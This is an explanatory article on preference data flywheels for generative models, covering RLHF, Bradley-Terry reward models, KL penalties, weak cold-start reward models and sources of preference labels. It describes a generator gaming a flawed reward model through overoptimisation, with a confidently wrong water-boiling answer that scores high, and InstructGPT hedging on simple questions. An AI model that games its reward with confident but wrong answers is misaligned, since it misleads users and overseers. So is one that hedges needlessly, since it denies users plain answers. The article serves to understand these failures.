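# Preference data flywheels for generative models: starting from a weak reward model

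## How does a generator learn from people's preferences?

A preference data flywheel is a repeated cycle for improving a generative model, or generator, which produces text, images, video or other outputs. The generator produces several outputs for the same request, and people mark which one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any output. The generator then trains to produce outputs that score well. One pass through these steps is a round, and the next round begins with the improved generator.

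Each round trains the generator with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and reward, and papers often use its term "policy" for the generator. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it and optimising the policy against that reward model. They trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that we can infer what people want from what they choose, and they credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard form.

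Developers train generators on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good picture. They also ask people to write example answers, but writing them is hard work. The main intuition, from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

### One prompt through the cycle

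A user asks a chatbot whether boiling tap water removes lead. The chatbot, which is the generator in this example, has already learned to write fluent text from a large body of documents (pretraining) and to answer questions by imitating human-written examples (supervised fine-tuning). It draws each next word at random from probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers. Answer A is that boiling kills germs but leaves the lead behind, and that the user should get a filter certified for lead. Answer B is a single line stating that boiling does not remove lead. A rater sees the two side by side and picks A.

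That choice becomes one record of preference data, consisting of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Both answers are correct. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternatives on the screen, and a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong. In some interfaces, users also rate how strongly they prefer an answer. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers often reduce these ratings to A or B before training. Image generators collect similar records during ordinary use. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each prompt, and the one the user selects counts as chosen.

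Next comes the reward model. It is typically a language model whose last layer puts out a single number in place of word probabilities. Suppose that it currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To compare those numbers with the rater's choice, developers turn them into a probability, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

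Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores. The gap between them is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1 divided by 1.45 is about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer A. Equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to another score. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives the raters' choices a higher probability. The loss on a single pair, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. For the rater's choice of A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction would have been larger. If the two scores could move freely, with a step size of 0.5, the choice of A would raise A's score by 0.5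 × 0.31, to about 1.36, and lower B's by the same amount, to about 0.24. The predicted preference for A would rise from 69% to 75%. A choice of B would have moved each score by 0.5 × 0.69, leaving them almost level, at about 0.86 for A and 0.74 for B.

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so adjusting it for this pair also changes the scores of answers that no rater has seen. The method needs this, since the generator will produce far more answers than people can rate. But it also means that an accidental pattern in a few ratings can affect the scores of other answers. For example, answer A was both more useful and longer than B, and one comparison isn't enough to determine which difference led the rater to prefer A.

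The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, so a score of 1.2 could come from fifty comparisons or fifty thousand. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes this kind of fitting, maximum likelihood estimation, as the most common approach and notes that it gives point estimates with no measure of uncertainty.

Now the generator trains. It answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a well-known one) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Raters take no part in this step. The algorithm tries to maximise

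average score − β × KL(generator ‖ reference model)

The average score pushes the generator towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The other term penalises change, measured by KL divergence, which is how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the generator now gives. An answer that used to appear once in a hundred tries and now appears once in ten has a log-ratio of ln 10, or about 2.3. The developer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

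The penalty helps keep outputs fluent and varied. It also keeps the generator close to the kind of output raters have already judged, where the reward model has some basis for its scores. If the penalty is too weak, the generator can overoptimise, meaning the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

In the ideal solution to this objective, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. In the lead question, the gap is now 1.11. If the generator used to give the two answers equally often, it will now give A about three times as often as B when β is 1, and more than 250 times as often when β is 0.2. With a weak penalty, the generator will therefore give A almost every time because of a modest difference in score, which may be based on only a few ratings.

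Developers can also use preference data without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, but requires more computation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under the KL-penalised objective, the ratio of the generator's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability implies a score for that answer. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the generator until they fit the raters' choices. Sparse or biased ratings can therefore skew the generator much as they skew a reward model.

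### Score, rating and quality

Suppose that partway through training, the generator starts giving a new answer to the lead question. Answer C is a confident, numbered procedure that tells the reader to boil the water for ten minutes, let it settle, then pour off the top and drink that. The advice is wrong, and anyone who follows it will keep drinking lead. A reward model trained mostly on comparisons that the longer answer won might give C a score of 1.9, well above A. A rater who knows something about lead would reject C at once, but one who doesn't, and who is paid by the item, might choose it.

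The score is the number the reward model gives an output. The rating is what raters say about the output, or would say if asked. Quality is how good the output is for the person who uses it. Answer C has a high score but low quality. A knowledgeable rater would rate it badly, while a hurried one would rate it well and so agree with the mistaken score.

Casper and colleagues note that the reward model learns from human approval, not from any ground truth about what is desirable, so a generator can gain reward by producing outputs that people rate well but that are not good. Their example is a language model that sounds confident when it is incorrect. Lambert lists other human biases that enter preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening.

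The usual mathematics mostly ignores errors that raters share. In the formal framework that Casper and colleagues lay out, a rater's desires match some reward function, and the rating depends on the rater, the output and random noise. They add that this framework fails to reflect reality in several ways. Random errors tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a preference for confident answers does not, because most raters share it. Another ten thousand ratings from the same people would bring the reward model's scores closer to their judgments, but the scores would still be wrong about answer C wherever those people are.

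This affects how one should interpret a reward model's accuracy. Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Because this test compares scores with ratings, it cannot detect the raters' own errors. It also covers only the kinds of output in the test set, which may not include anything like C. In the tap water example, there is plainly a quality beyond what attentive people prefer, though one might doubt that this is true of a joke or a picture.

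### Repeating the cycle, and the word "flywheel"

The steps so far fit in one round. According to Casper and colleagues, developers in practice either repeat the steps or perform them synchronously, and the word "online" can refer to both arrangements. In the stricter sense, online learning means updating after each new piece of data. The Stanford slides use the term for incremental updates on streaming data and give the example of Elo ratings, which adjust a chess player's rating after every game. The small shift in the scores of answers A and B was an Elo update expressed in different units. In the looser sense, "online" training includes training in separate rounds, where developers collect a batch of ratings on the current generator, retrain, and collect another batch, perhaps weeks later. A generator trained in such rounds may spend a long time with an unchanged reward model.

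The term "on-policy" has loosened in the same way. In reinforcement learning, it strictly means data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it for ratings of outputs from the current family of models.

The flywheel metaphor comes from management writing. *The Flywheel Effect*, an excerpt from Collins's 2001 business book *Good to Great*, describes an imaginary metal disk thirty feet across and weighing about 5,000 pounds. It takes hours of pushing to turn the disk once. With more pushing in the same direction, it gathers speed until its own weight carries it around and the same effort produces far more motion than at the start. Amazon adopted the idea in 2001, after the dot-com bust, according to Collins's *Turning the Flywheel*. In Amazon's version, lower prices bring in customers, customers attract independent sellers, and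 the extra traffic and revenue fund further price cuts (Fortune, 2020).

Technology investors and start-ups then substituted data for prices. In *The Power of Data Network Effects*, the investor Turck describes products that improve as their users contribute data, and so attract more use. CB Insights, a market-research company, called this loop a "data flywheel" in an article from about 2017, and admitted that it had spent four years failing to start one. It had asked investors and start-ups to submit data but had offered them nothing in return.

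Writers on generative models now use "flywheel" for at least two kinds of training loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a loop that uses conversations with users. Developers at Meta deploy each new version of a conversational model, then select training data from the conversations that follow. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop that uses the model's own work. The latest version of an agent that operates computer interfaces attempts tasks, and filtered records of those attempts are used to train the next version.

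The flywheel metaphor implies that each turn makes the next one easier. This is plausible for preference data, because a better generator attracts more users, who can supply more ratings, which make for a better reward model. But as a generator improves, its outputs may become more similar in quality, and close comparisons are hard to judge. Lambert shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so alike in content that a developer learns little from the choice between them. The *Management Science* paper *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* gives an economic reason for caution. In its model, a firm that hires an outside provider to build its algorithm can lose profit by collecting too much data per user, partly because the extra data change the provider's incentive to improve the product.

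The metaphor also leaves out how the direction of the push is chosen. Collins's disk speeds up because every push goes the same way, but in a preference loop the reward model sets the direction, and it has the least data to learn from during the first few turns. Turck uses the term "cold start" for a product that needs data to improve and has none yet. In a preference loop, the cold start is the stage when people have rated few or none of the generator's own outputs, but the reward model's scores already determine what the generator learns to produce.

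## Why is the first reward model usually weak?

A system that learns preferences from choices starts with no choices to learn from. According to *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), it can then rely only on a prior, meaning whatever it assumes beforehand. Developers usually fit good priors to past choices, which a new task lacks. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) uses "cold start" to mean learning with no labelled data. Developers of a text or image generator can usually collect some ratings early on, but people rate what the generator produces today, and the reward model will have to score what the generator produces after training.

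Papers on language models also use "cold start" for a short stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. *CE-RM* (2026), for example, describes cold-starting a reward model on a small set of worked evaluations from a larger model, Qwen3-Max. This deliberate training stage is different from the cold-start problem, which is a shortage of ratings.

The shortage is hard to escape because a reward model needs ratings of excellent outputs to learn what separates them from good ones, and an untrained generator produces few excellent outputs. A good reward model could train the generator to produce more, but building that reward model requires the missing ratings. Suppose one output in a thousand is excellent and raters compare 2,000 random pairs. They will see about four excellent outputs, each almost certainly paired with an ordinary one. The chance that even one of the pairs contains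 two excellent outputs is about 1 in 500, so these ratings can't produce a good reward model.

Developers can get excellent answers from a stronger model, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model trained on them may learn the stronger model's superficial habits. In their tests, adding 5,000 such answers to 5,000 of the generator's own did not help a Bradley-Terry reward model guide the generator. They note that other teams have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

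### Four causes

The most obvious cause is too few labels. In simulations by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The number of comparisons can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person reading one prompt. When the team shuffled these comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together during training solved this and improved accuracy on new pairs.

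Early labels also tend to be worse. Lambert says teams buying preference data should expect to throw away a larger share of the first batches, while they and the supplier are still working out the instructions. Careful selection can make up for some loss of volume. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on about 54,000 machine-filtered pairs with others trained on about 30,000 that people had also reviewed. The reviewed set gave slightly better results despite being smaller. The larger of the two model sizes averaged 71.4% accuracy when trained on the reviewed set and 70.4% when trained on the machine-filtered set.

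Raters also disagree with each other. The raters whose choices trained InstructGPT's reward model had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, which hadn't taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarization project in which the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

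This disagreement puts a ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy, because even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be wrong whenever a rater sided with the minority. The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, an agreement rate of 72.6% means a ceiling of 72.6%. If they instead split about 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters still agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but the ceiling is 84%. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters outside them. The models may therefore have been almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

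The closer a pair of answers is, the more ratings it takes to average out random disagreement. When raters split 84 to 16 on a pair, a majority vote of three picks the more popular answer 93% of the time, but only 57% of the time when they split 55 to 45.

A poor generator makes this worse, because its outputs may all be bad in similar ways. In the tap water question, suppose the generator has not yet learned that boiling does not remove lead. Every answer recommends boiling, and the answers differ only in length and tone, so raters have to choose on those. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, an error that both answers share cancels out. The reward model would learn a lot about style from thousands of these comparisons without learning anything about lead.

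Hu and colleagues met a simple version of this problem with factual questions, where two responses can be identical, which gives the pair no training value and wastes the annotator's time. They had GPT-4 score both responses from 1 to 5, then dropped pairs with equal scores and pairs with scores so far apart that a reward model could already distinguish the responses. About 20% of the prepared samples remained after this filter, an earlier prompt filter and human review. They also argue that at least the preferred response should come from a model as good as or better than the one being trained, and suggest using a larger model or GPT-4.

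Users of a poor generator may also not send the kinds of requests needed to train a better one. Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had to ask its raters to write some before it could train the first InstructGPT models.

The last cause is distribution shift, which would remain even with many careful ratings of varied outputs. People can rate only outputs that already exist, and training then changes what the generator produces. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a case in which the KL divergence from the starting model rose above 25 during PPO training. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, so 25 corresponds to a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion. Raters who sampled from the starting model would almost never have seen the answers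 that the trained model gives.

That number is less worrying than it sounds, because over a 200-word answer it amounts to raising the probability of each word by about 13%, and a reward model can often score a new wording of a familiar answer. Features that appeared in no rated answer are a greater danger, because the reward model's scores for them are only guesses. Answer C's numbered procedure may be one of these features.

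### Three measures of weakness

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs the model ranks correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on the test pairs, and will be high if one output is clearly better in most of them.

Reward models are often much less accurate when comparing the best outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each prompt and a second model checks. They used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. Rubrics written from the prompt alone matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66% of pairs from a weak generator but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. The 40% is below chance because two strong answers often met the same criteria, and ties counted as errors. When GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of very good answers, agreement on the stronger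 generator's pairs rose to 49%. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar drop on better outputs with reward models trained on human ratings.

Training the generator makes the reward model's errors on high-scoring outputs especially harmful. Suppose a generator's outputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL-penalised objective weights outputs by e^(score/β), so the top-scoring tenth gets 15% of the probability when β is 1 and 63% when β is 0.1. In the second case, most of the trained generator's outputs come from the range where the reward model had the least training data.

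Zhang and colleagues calculated how different reward model errors affect results in this setting. When the reward model reversed the order of the best outputs, results looked acceptable while the generator stayed close to its starting point, but they collapsed as training went further. When it ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly, results came close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

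The remaining measure is coverage, which is about whether the rated outputs resemble the ones that the reward model will have to score. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it with a ratio:

probability that the trained generator gives an output / probability of that output in the process that produced the rated data

Coverage is good if this ratio is small for every output. If its largest value is C, the reward model's average error on the new outputs can be as much as C times its average error on outputs like the rated ones.

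A modest KL divergence does not guarantee good coverage. Suppose the original generator gave a particular answer once in a million tries and the trained generator gives it once in ten, while the other answers keep their relative frequencies. The probability ratio for that answer is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only about 1.1. Song and colleagues make the general point that the error can grow exponentially between the reference model and the trained generator even when KL divergence is bounded. Coverage is also hard to check in advance, because a developer can't compute the ratio until the generator has changed.

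### What a weak score is worth

A reward model with low pairwise accuracy can still be useful. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the average relation between them. Their correlation is r, which is 0 if the score carries no information about quality and 1 if it is perfect. For two outputs picked at random, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also jointly normal with correlation r. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the probability of this is

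pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 75% to a correlation of 0.71.

In best-of-n sampling with 16 outputs, if scores follow a bell curve, the highest score lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. With a perfect score, that is also the gain in quality. With an imperfect one, the expected gain is r times as large. The reward model with 60% accuracy therefore yields a gain of about 0.55 standard deviations, nearly a third of the possible improvement, and its average pick is better than about 71% of the generator's ordinary outputs. The reward model with 75% accuracy yields a gain of about 1.25 standard deviations.

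The reward model's errors are random, so it is as likely to overestimate a good output as a bad one, and choosing the highest score still favours quality on average. This assumes that the relation between score and quality stays linear up to the highest scores, so that they are as informative about quality as the middling ones.

A small flaw can break that assumption while barely changing pairwise accuracy. Suppose that one output in a hundred is like answer C, with a higher score than any ordinary output but quality three standard deviations below average. Pairwise accuracy for the better reward model falls only from 75% to about 73.5%. But a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one such output, which the system will pick, so the average gain drops from 1.25 to about 0.6. The weaker reward model's gain drops to almost zero. With 100 outputs instead of 16, even the better reward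 model would be harmful, because the batch would contain an answer like C 63% of the time, and the average pick would be more than a standard deviation worse than an ordinary output.

A low correlation alone is therefore weak evidence about the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports this with a proof that, however low the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, there is at least one decision problem in which maximising a cautious lower bound built from the proxy leads to the policy that is best under the true reward. The proof does not show that such problems are common.

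### Why accuracy does not predict training success

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size, which gives a reward model another way to be weak. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores across the generator's current outputs for a prompt.

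A reward model that scores answer A 0.801 and answer B 0.800 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 1.2 and 0.4. But reinforcement learning raises an output's probability according to how far its score exceeds the generator's average, so the generator hardly changes if all its likely outputs have almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

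They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the generator, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The proof uses a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. The inaccurate reward model works because it gives one good output a much higher score than everything else. The generator quickly learns to produce that output, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

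To test this on real language models, the team simulated human raters with an existing reward model, called the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. With all scores normalised to the same scale, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. This sixth model raised the true reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter generator much more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

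After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. The comparison included a reward model designed to be accurate but to improve the generator slowly, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

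High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are inaccurate. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every generator, and its own score rose the most. True reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the reward model, so it can also be low at a cold start. If an early generator's answers are nearly alike, most reward models will give them nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better than another for training some generators and worse for training others.

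A public test can fail to reveal this weakness. In the same simulation, the reward model trained only on the public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the generator it was meant to train. The reward model trained only on the generator's outputs ranked 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the generator's pairs correctly. A developer who relied on the public test would have chosen the first model, although training against reward models of that type tended to raise their scores without improving true reward.

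*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between how reward models score in tests and how well they work in training. On most of the benchmark's tasks, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. When 17 reward models were used for PPO training, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good generators, provided they suited the generator. Some of the top scorers did much worse because they had started from a different base model than the generator. Training a reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe behind a high-scoring one, instead of using the finished model.

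## Where can the first preference data come from?

The first preference labels have to come from a person, another model or a fixed rule that picks the better output in each pair. The choice of source affects the price of the data, how closely the rated outputs resemble the new generator's, and which mistakes the reward model learns.

### Demonstrations, then paid comparisons

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers, mostly from the fine-tuned model, which gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs in total. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts.

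The demonstrations gave the contractors reasonable answers to compare, and a modest number was enough. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On requests from OpenAI's customers, these models did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to public collections favouring tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

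Most of the cost is labour. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-3. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data, delivered weekly over six weeks, costs about $500,000. A first-time team may find in the later weeks that its generator isn't improving, but the contract obliges it to keep collecting comparisons of outputs it has little confidence in. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so the data don't show where a second person would have disagreed.

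The reward model learns the preferences of a particular group of people doing a particular job. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT later hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging as a result of the instruction.

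### Public votes

Users of online forums have been ranking each other's answers for years, and anyone can download the rankings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses them for "preference model pre-training", in which the reward model trains first on millions of pairs from public sites, then on a small set of comparisons for the target task.

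Most of their pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each answer received a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. Two answers to the same question formed a pair if their scores differed. An answer with 20 upvotes and one with 12 both score 4, so they would not form a pair unless the asker had accepted one of them. An answer with 2 upvotes scores 2 and would be the worse answer in a pair with either. Stack Exchange provided 5.8 million training pairs, Reddit comments another 1.1 million, and Wikipedia 1.4 million. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that had undone suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as better.

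Pre-training on this mixture helped most when task data were scarce. With 500 pairs for the final task, it clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters but did not help smaller models. With 5,000 pairs, the improvement was smaller.

Askell and colleagues got better results with two adjustments. First, they split each pair in two, so that the model learned separately that the winning text was good and that the losing text was bad. This raised accuracy by about 5 points at 500 task pairs. They think the model later has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking. Second, they also trained the model to imitate the better text in each pair. Without this, pre-training gave worse results than no pre-training once there were more task data. They hypothesize that a model trained only on the pairs tends to learn trivial features such as length.

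In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed that tendency directly while training on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Very early in training, their model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the more popular answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was more popular rose slowly over the rest of training, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed roughly level. A developer who stops after a small number of votes would therefore get a reward model that mostly prefers longer answers.

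In the same project, vote pre-training again helped most when the dataset was small. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on about 7,000 human comparisons, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% on OffsetBias, a test that pairs well-written but wrong answers with better ones. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy only from 83.4% to 85.7%. The choice of forum also mattered. On the RewardBench test, reward models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site averaged 84.4% with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data.

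Forum votes usually rate human writing, which is one weakness that more votes would not fix. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes a reward model, trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes, that scored evidence-based answers from a language model below irrelevant human answers to related questions. A new generator's outputs would be just as unlike the text such a reward model was trained on.

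Votes also measure popularity, which is not the same as quality. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a model trained on joke upvotes up to 2018 scored 0.741 on later jokes, while one trained on all years scored 0.783. Changing tastes may explain much of the gap, although the first model also had less training data. The paper warns that popular posts appear on the web many times, so a language model pretrained on the web might recognise them and predict their popularity from familiarity. Turning votes into pairs also discards the vote margin. *VPO* (2024) recovers some of this information by using the two vote totals to set a target probability for each pair.

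### A free tool that records choices

Image developers can't rely on forum votes the same way, because they need several pictures made from the same prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, offered people a free image generator and recorded which images they preferred. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. The team had also tried showing four images, and showing two without the option of a tie, but the version with two images and a tie option produced the most engagement and the best agreement between raters.

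By the time the paper was written, the app had gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users, or about 14.5 per prompt. The winner stays on screen, so by the tenth choice, a user who chooses consistently and never declares a tie is comparing a new image with the best of the previous ten. This helps supply the comparisons between excellent outputs that random pairs lack.

The users were unpaid, but the project still had to generate the images and keep out bad data. The team required users to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, banned people who judged too fast or ran several copies of the app at once, and capped each user at 1,000 choices, a limit it raised from time to time. Training PickScore, a reward model that started from the public image-and-text model CLIP-H, took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

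On 500 held-out comparisons, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, with half a point for some ties. Random guessing would have scored 56.8%, and human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%. The sampling error with 500 comparisons is about two points, so PickScore's lead over the experts is uncertain. ImageReward, another image reward model from 2023, scored 61.1% on the Pick-a-Pic users' choices, which is too far behind PickScore to be explained by sampling error. It had learned from annotators recruited to judge images for other people's prompts.

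Part of the reason may be that annotators don't know exactly what the user wanted. Kirstain and colleagues point out that a user has a picture in mind and writes a prompt that may leave out much of it. The user can tell which image comes closer to that picture, but an annotator can judge only by the prompt. This is the main argument for collecting choices from the people who wanted the output.

These users have their own biases, however. The team recruited them on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and the average user contributed about 150 choices, so the data reflects the tastes of a few thousand enthusiasts. PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. The users' tastes also differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's records of its 631 most active users to fit a separate reward for each, whereas an ordinary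 reward model averages over everyone.

The images came from versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model, so a reward model trained on them would still face distribution shift when scoring images from a new generator. A developer can avoid this by adding the new generator to the app, and Kirstain and colleagues invited other researchers to add theirs.

### Labels from another model

A language model can also replace the human rater, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its reinforcement learning stage, a generator writes two answers to a potentially harmful request. A second model reads both answers and a written principle for choosing between them, and the probability it assigns to each answer becomes the label. People still supplied the helpfulness labels. In 2023, Google researchers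 used the name RLAIF for a version in which an off-the-shelf language model compares outputs such as summaries.

The judge can label the new generator's own outputs on the day they appear, which paid raters can rarely do. The developer mostly has to write instructions. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a task description, a list of criteria, the two responses and, optionally, a few worked examples. They warn that the labels depend on the wording of the instructions, the difficulty of the task, and the judge's own ability and biases.

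*RLTHF* tested GPT-4o as a judge on two existing human datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, a small generator was trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels, and its answers were compared with the ones it gave before DPO. The trained version won 49.2% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 59.2% on TL;DR. With the original human labels, the paper's appendix reports 51.0% and 59.4%.

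GPT-4o's labels were therefore almost as useful as people's in this test, although neither set helped much on HH-RLHF. However, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided which answers won. If the two models share biases that people don't, the test would overstate the value of GPT-4o's labels.

### A borrowed reward model

Many reward models are public, so a developer can download one and score the new generator's outputs at almost no cost. The developer can use the scores to guide training directly, or to rank pairs of outputs and train a new reward model on them. Lambert says many teams new to the field use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model to avoid collecting human data from scratch.

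The borrowed model does the least damage when people still make the final decision. Hu and colleagues used one only to find prompts worth sending to raters. GPT-4 and their own generator both answered each prompt, and the borrowed model scored the two answers. If GPT-4's answer didn't score higher by a set margin, the team assumed their generator could already handle the prompt and dropped the prompt. This removed about 10% of prompts. A scoring error at this stage may keep an unhelpful prompt or drop a useful one, but it doesn't put a wrong preference into the data.

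Errors matter more when the borrowed model is the judge, and Pick-a-Pic suggests how much accuracy a developer might lose. PickScore, which was trained on choices from the Pick-a-Pic app, predicted the choices of the app's users 13.7 points better than random guessing. HPS, a public image reward model from another project, was 9.9 points better than guessing, and ImageReward was 4.3 points better. A developer who borrowed ImageReward would have had about a third of PickScore's advantage over guessing. Without any ratings, the developer also could not have known in advance that HPS was the better one to borrow.

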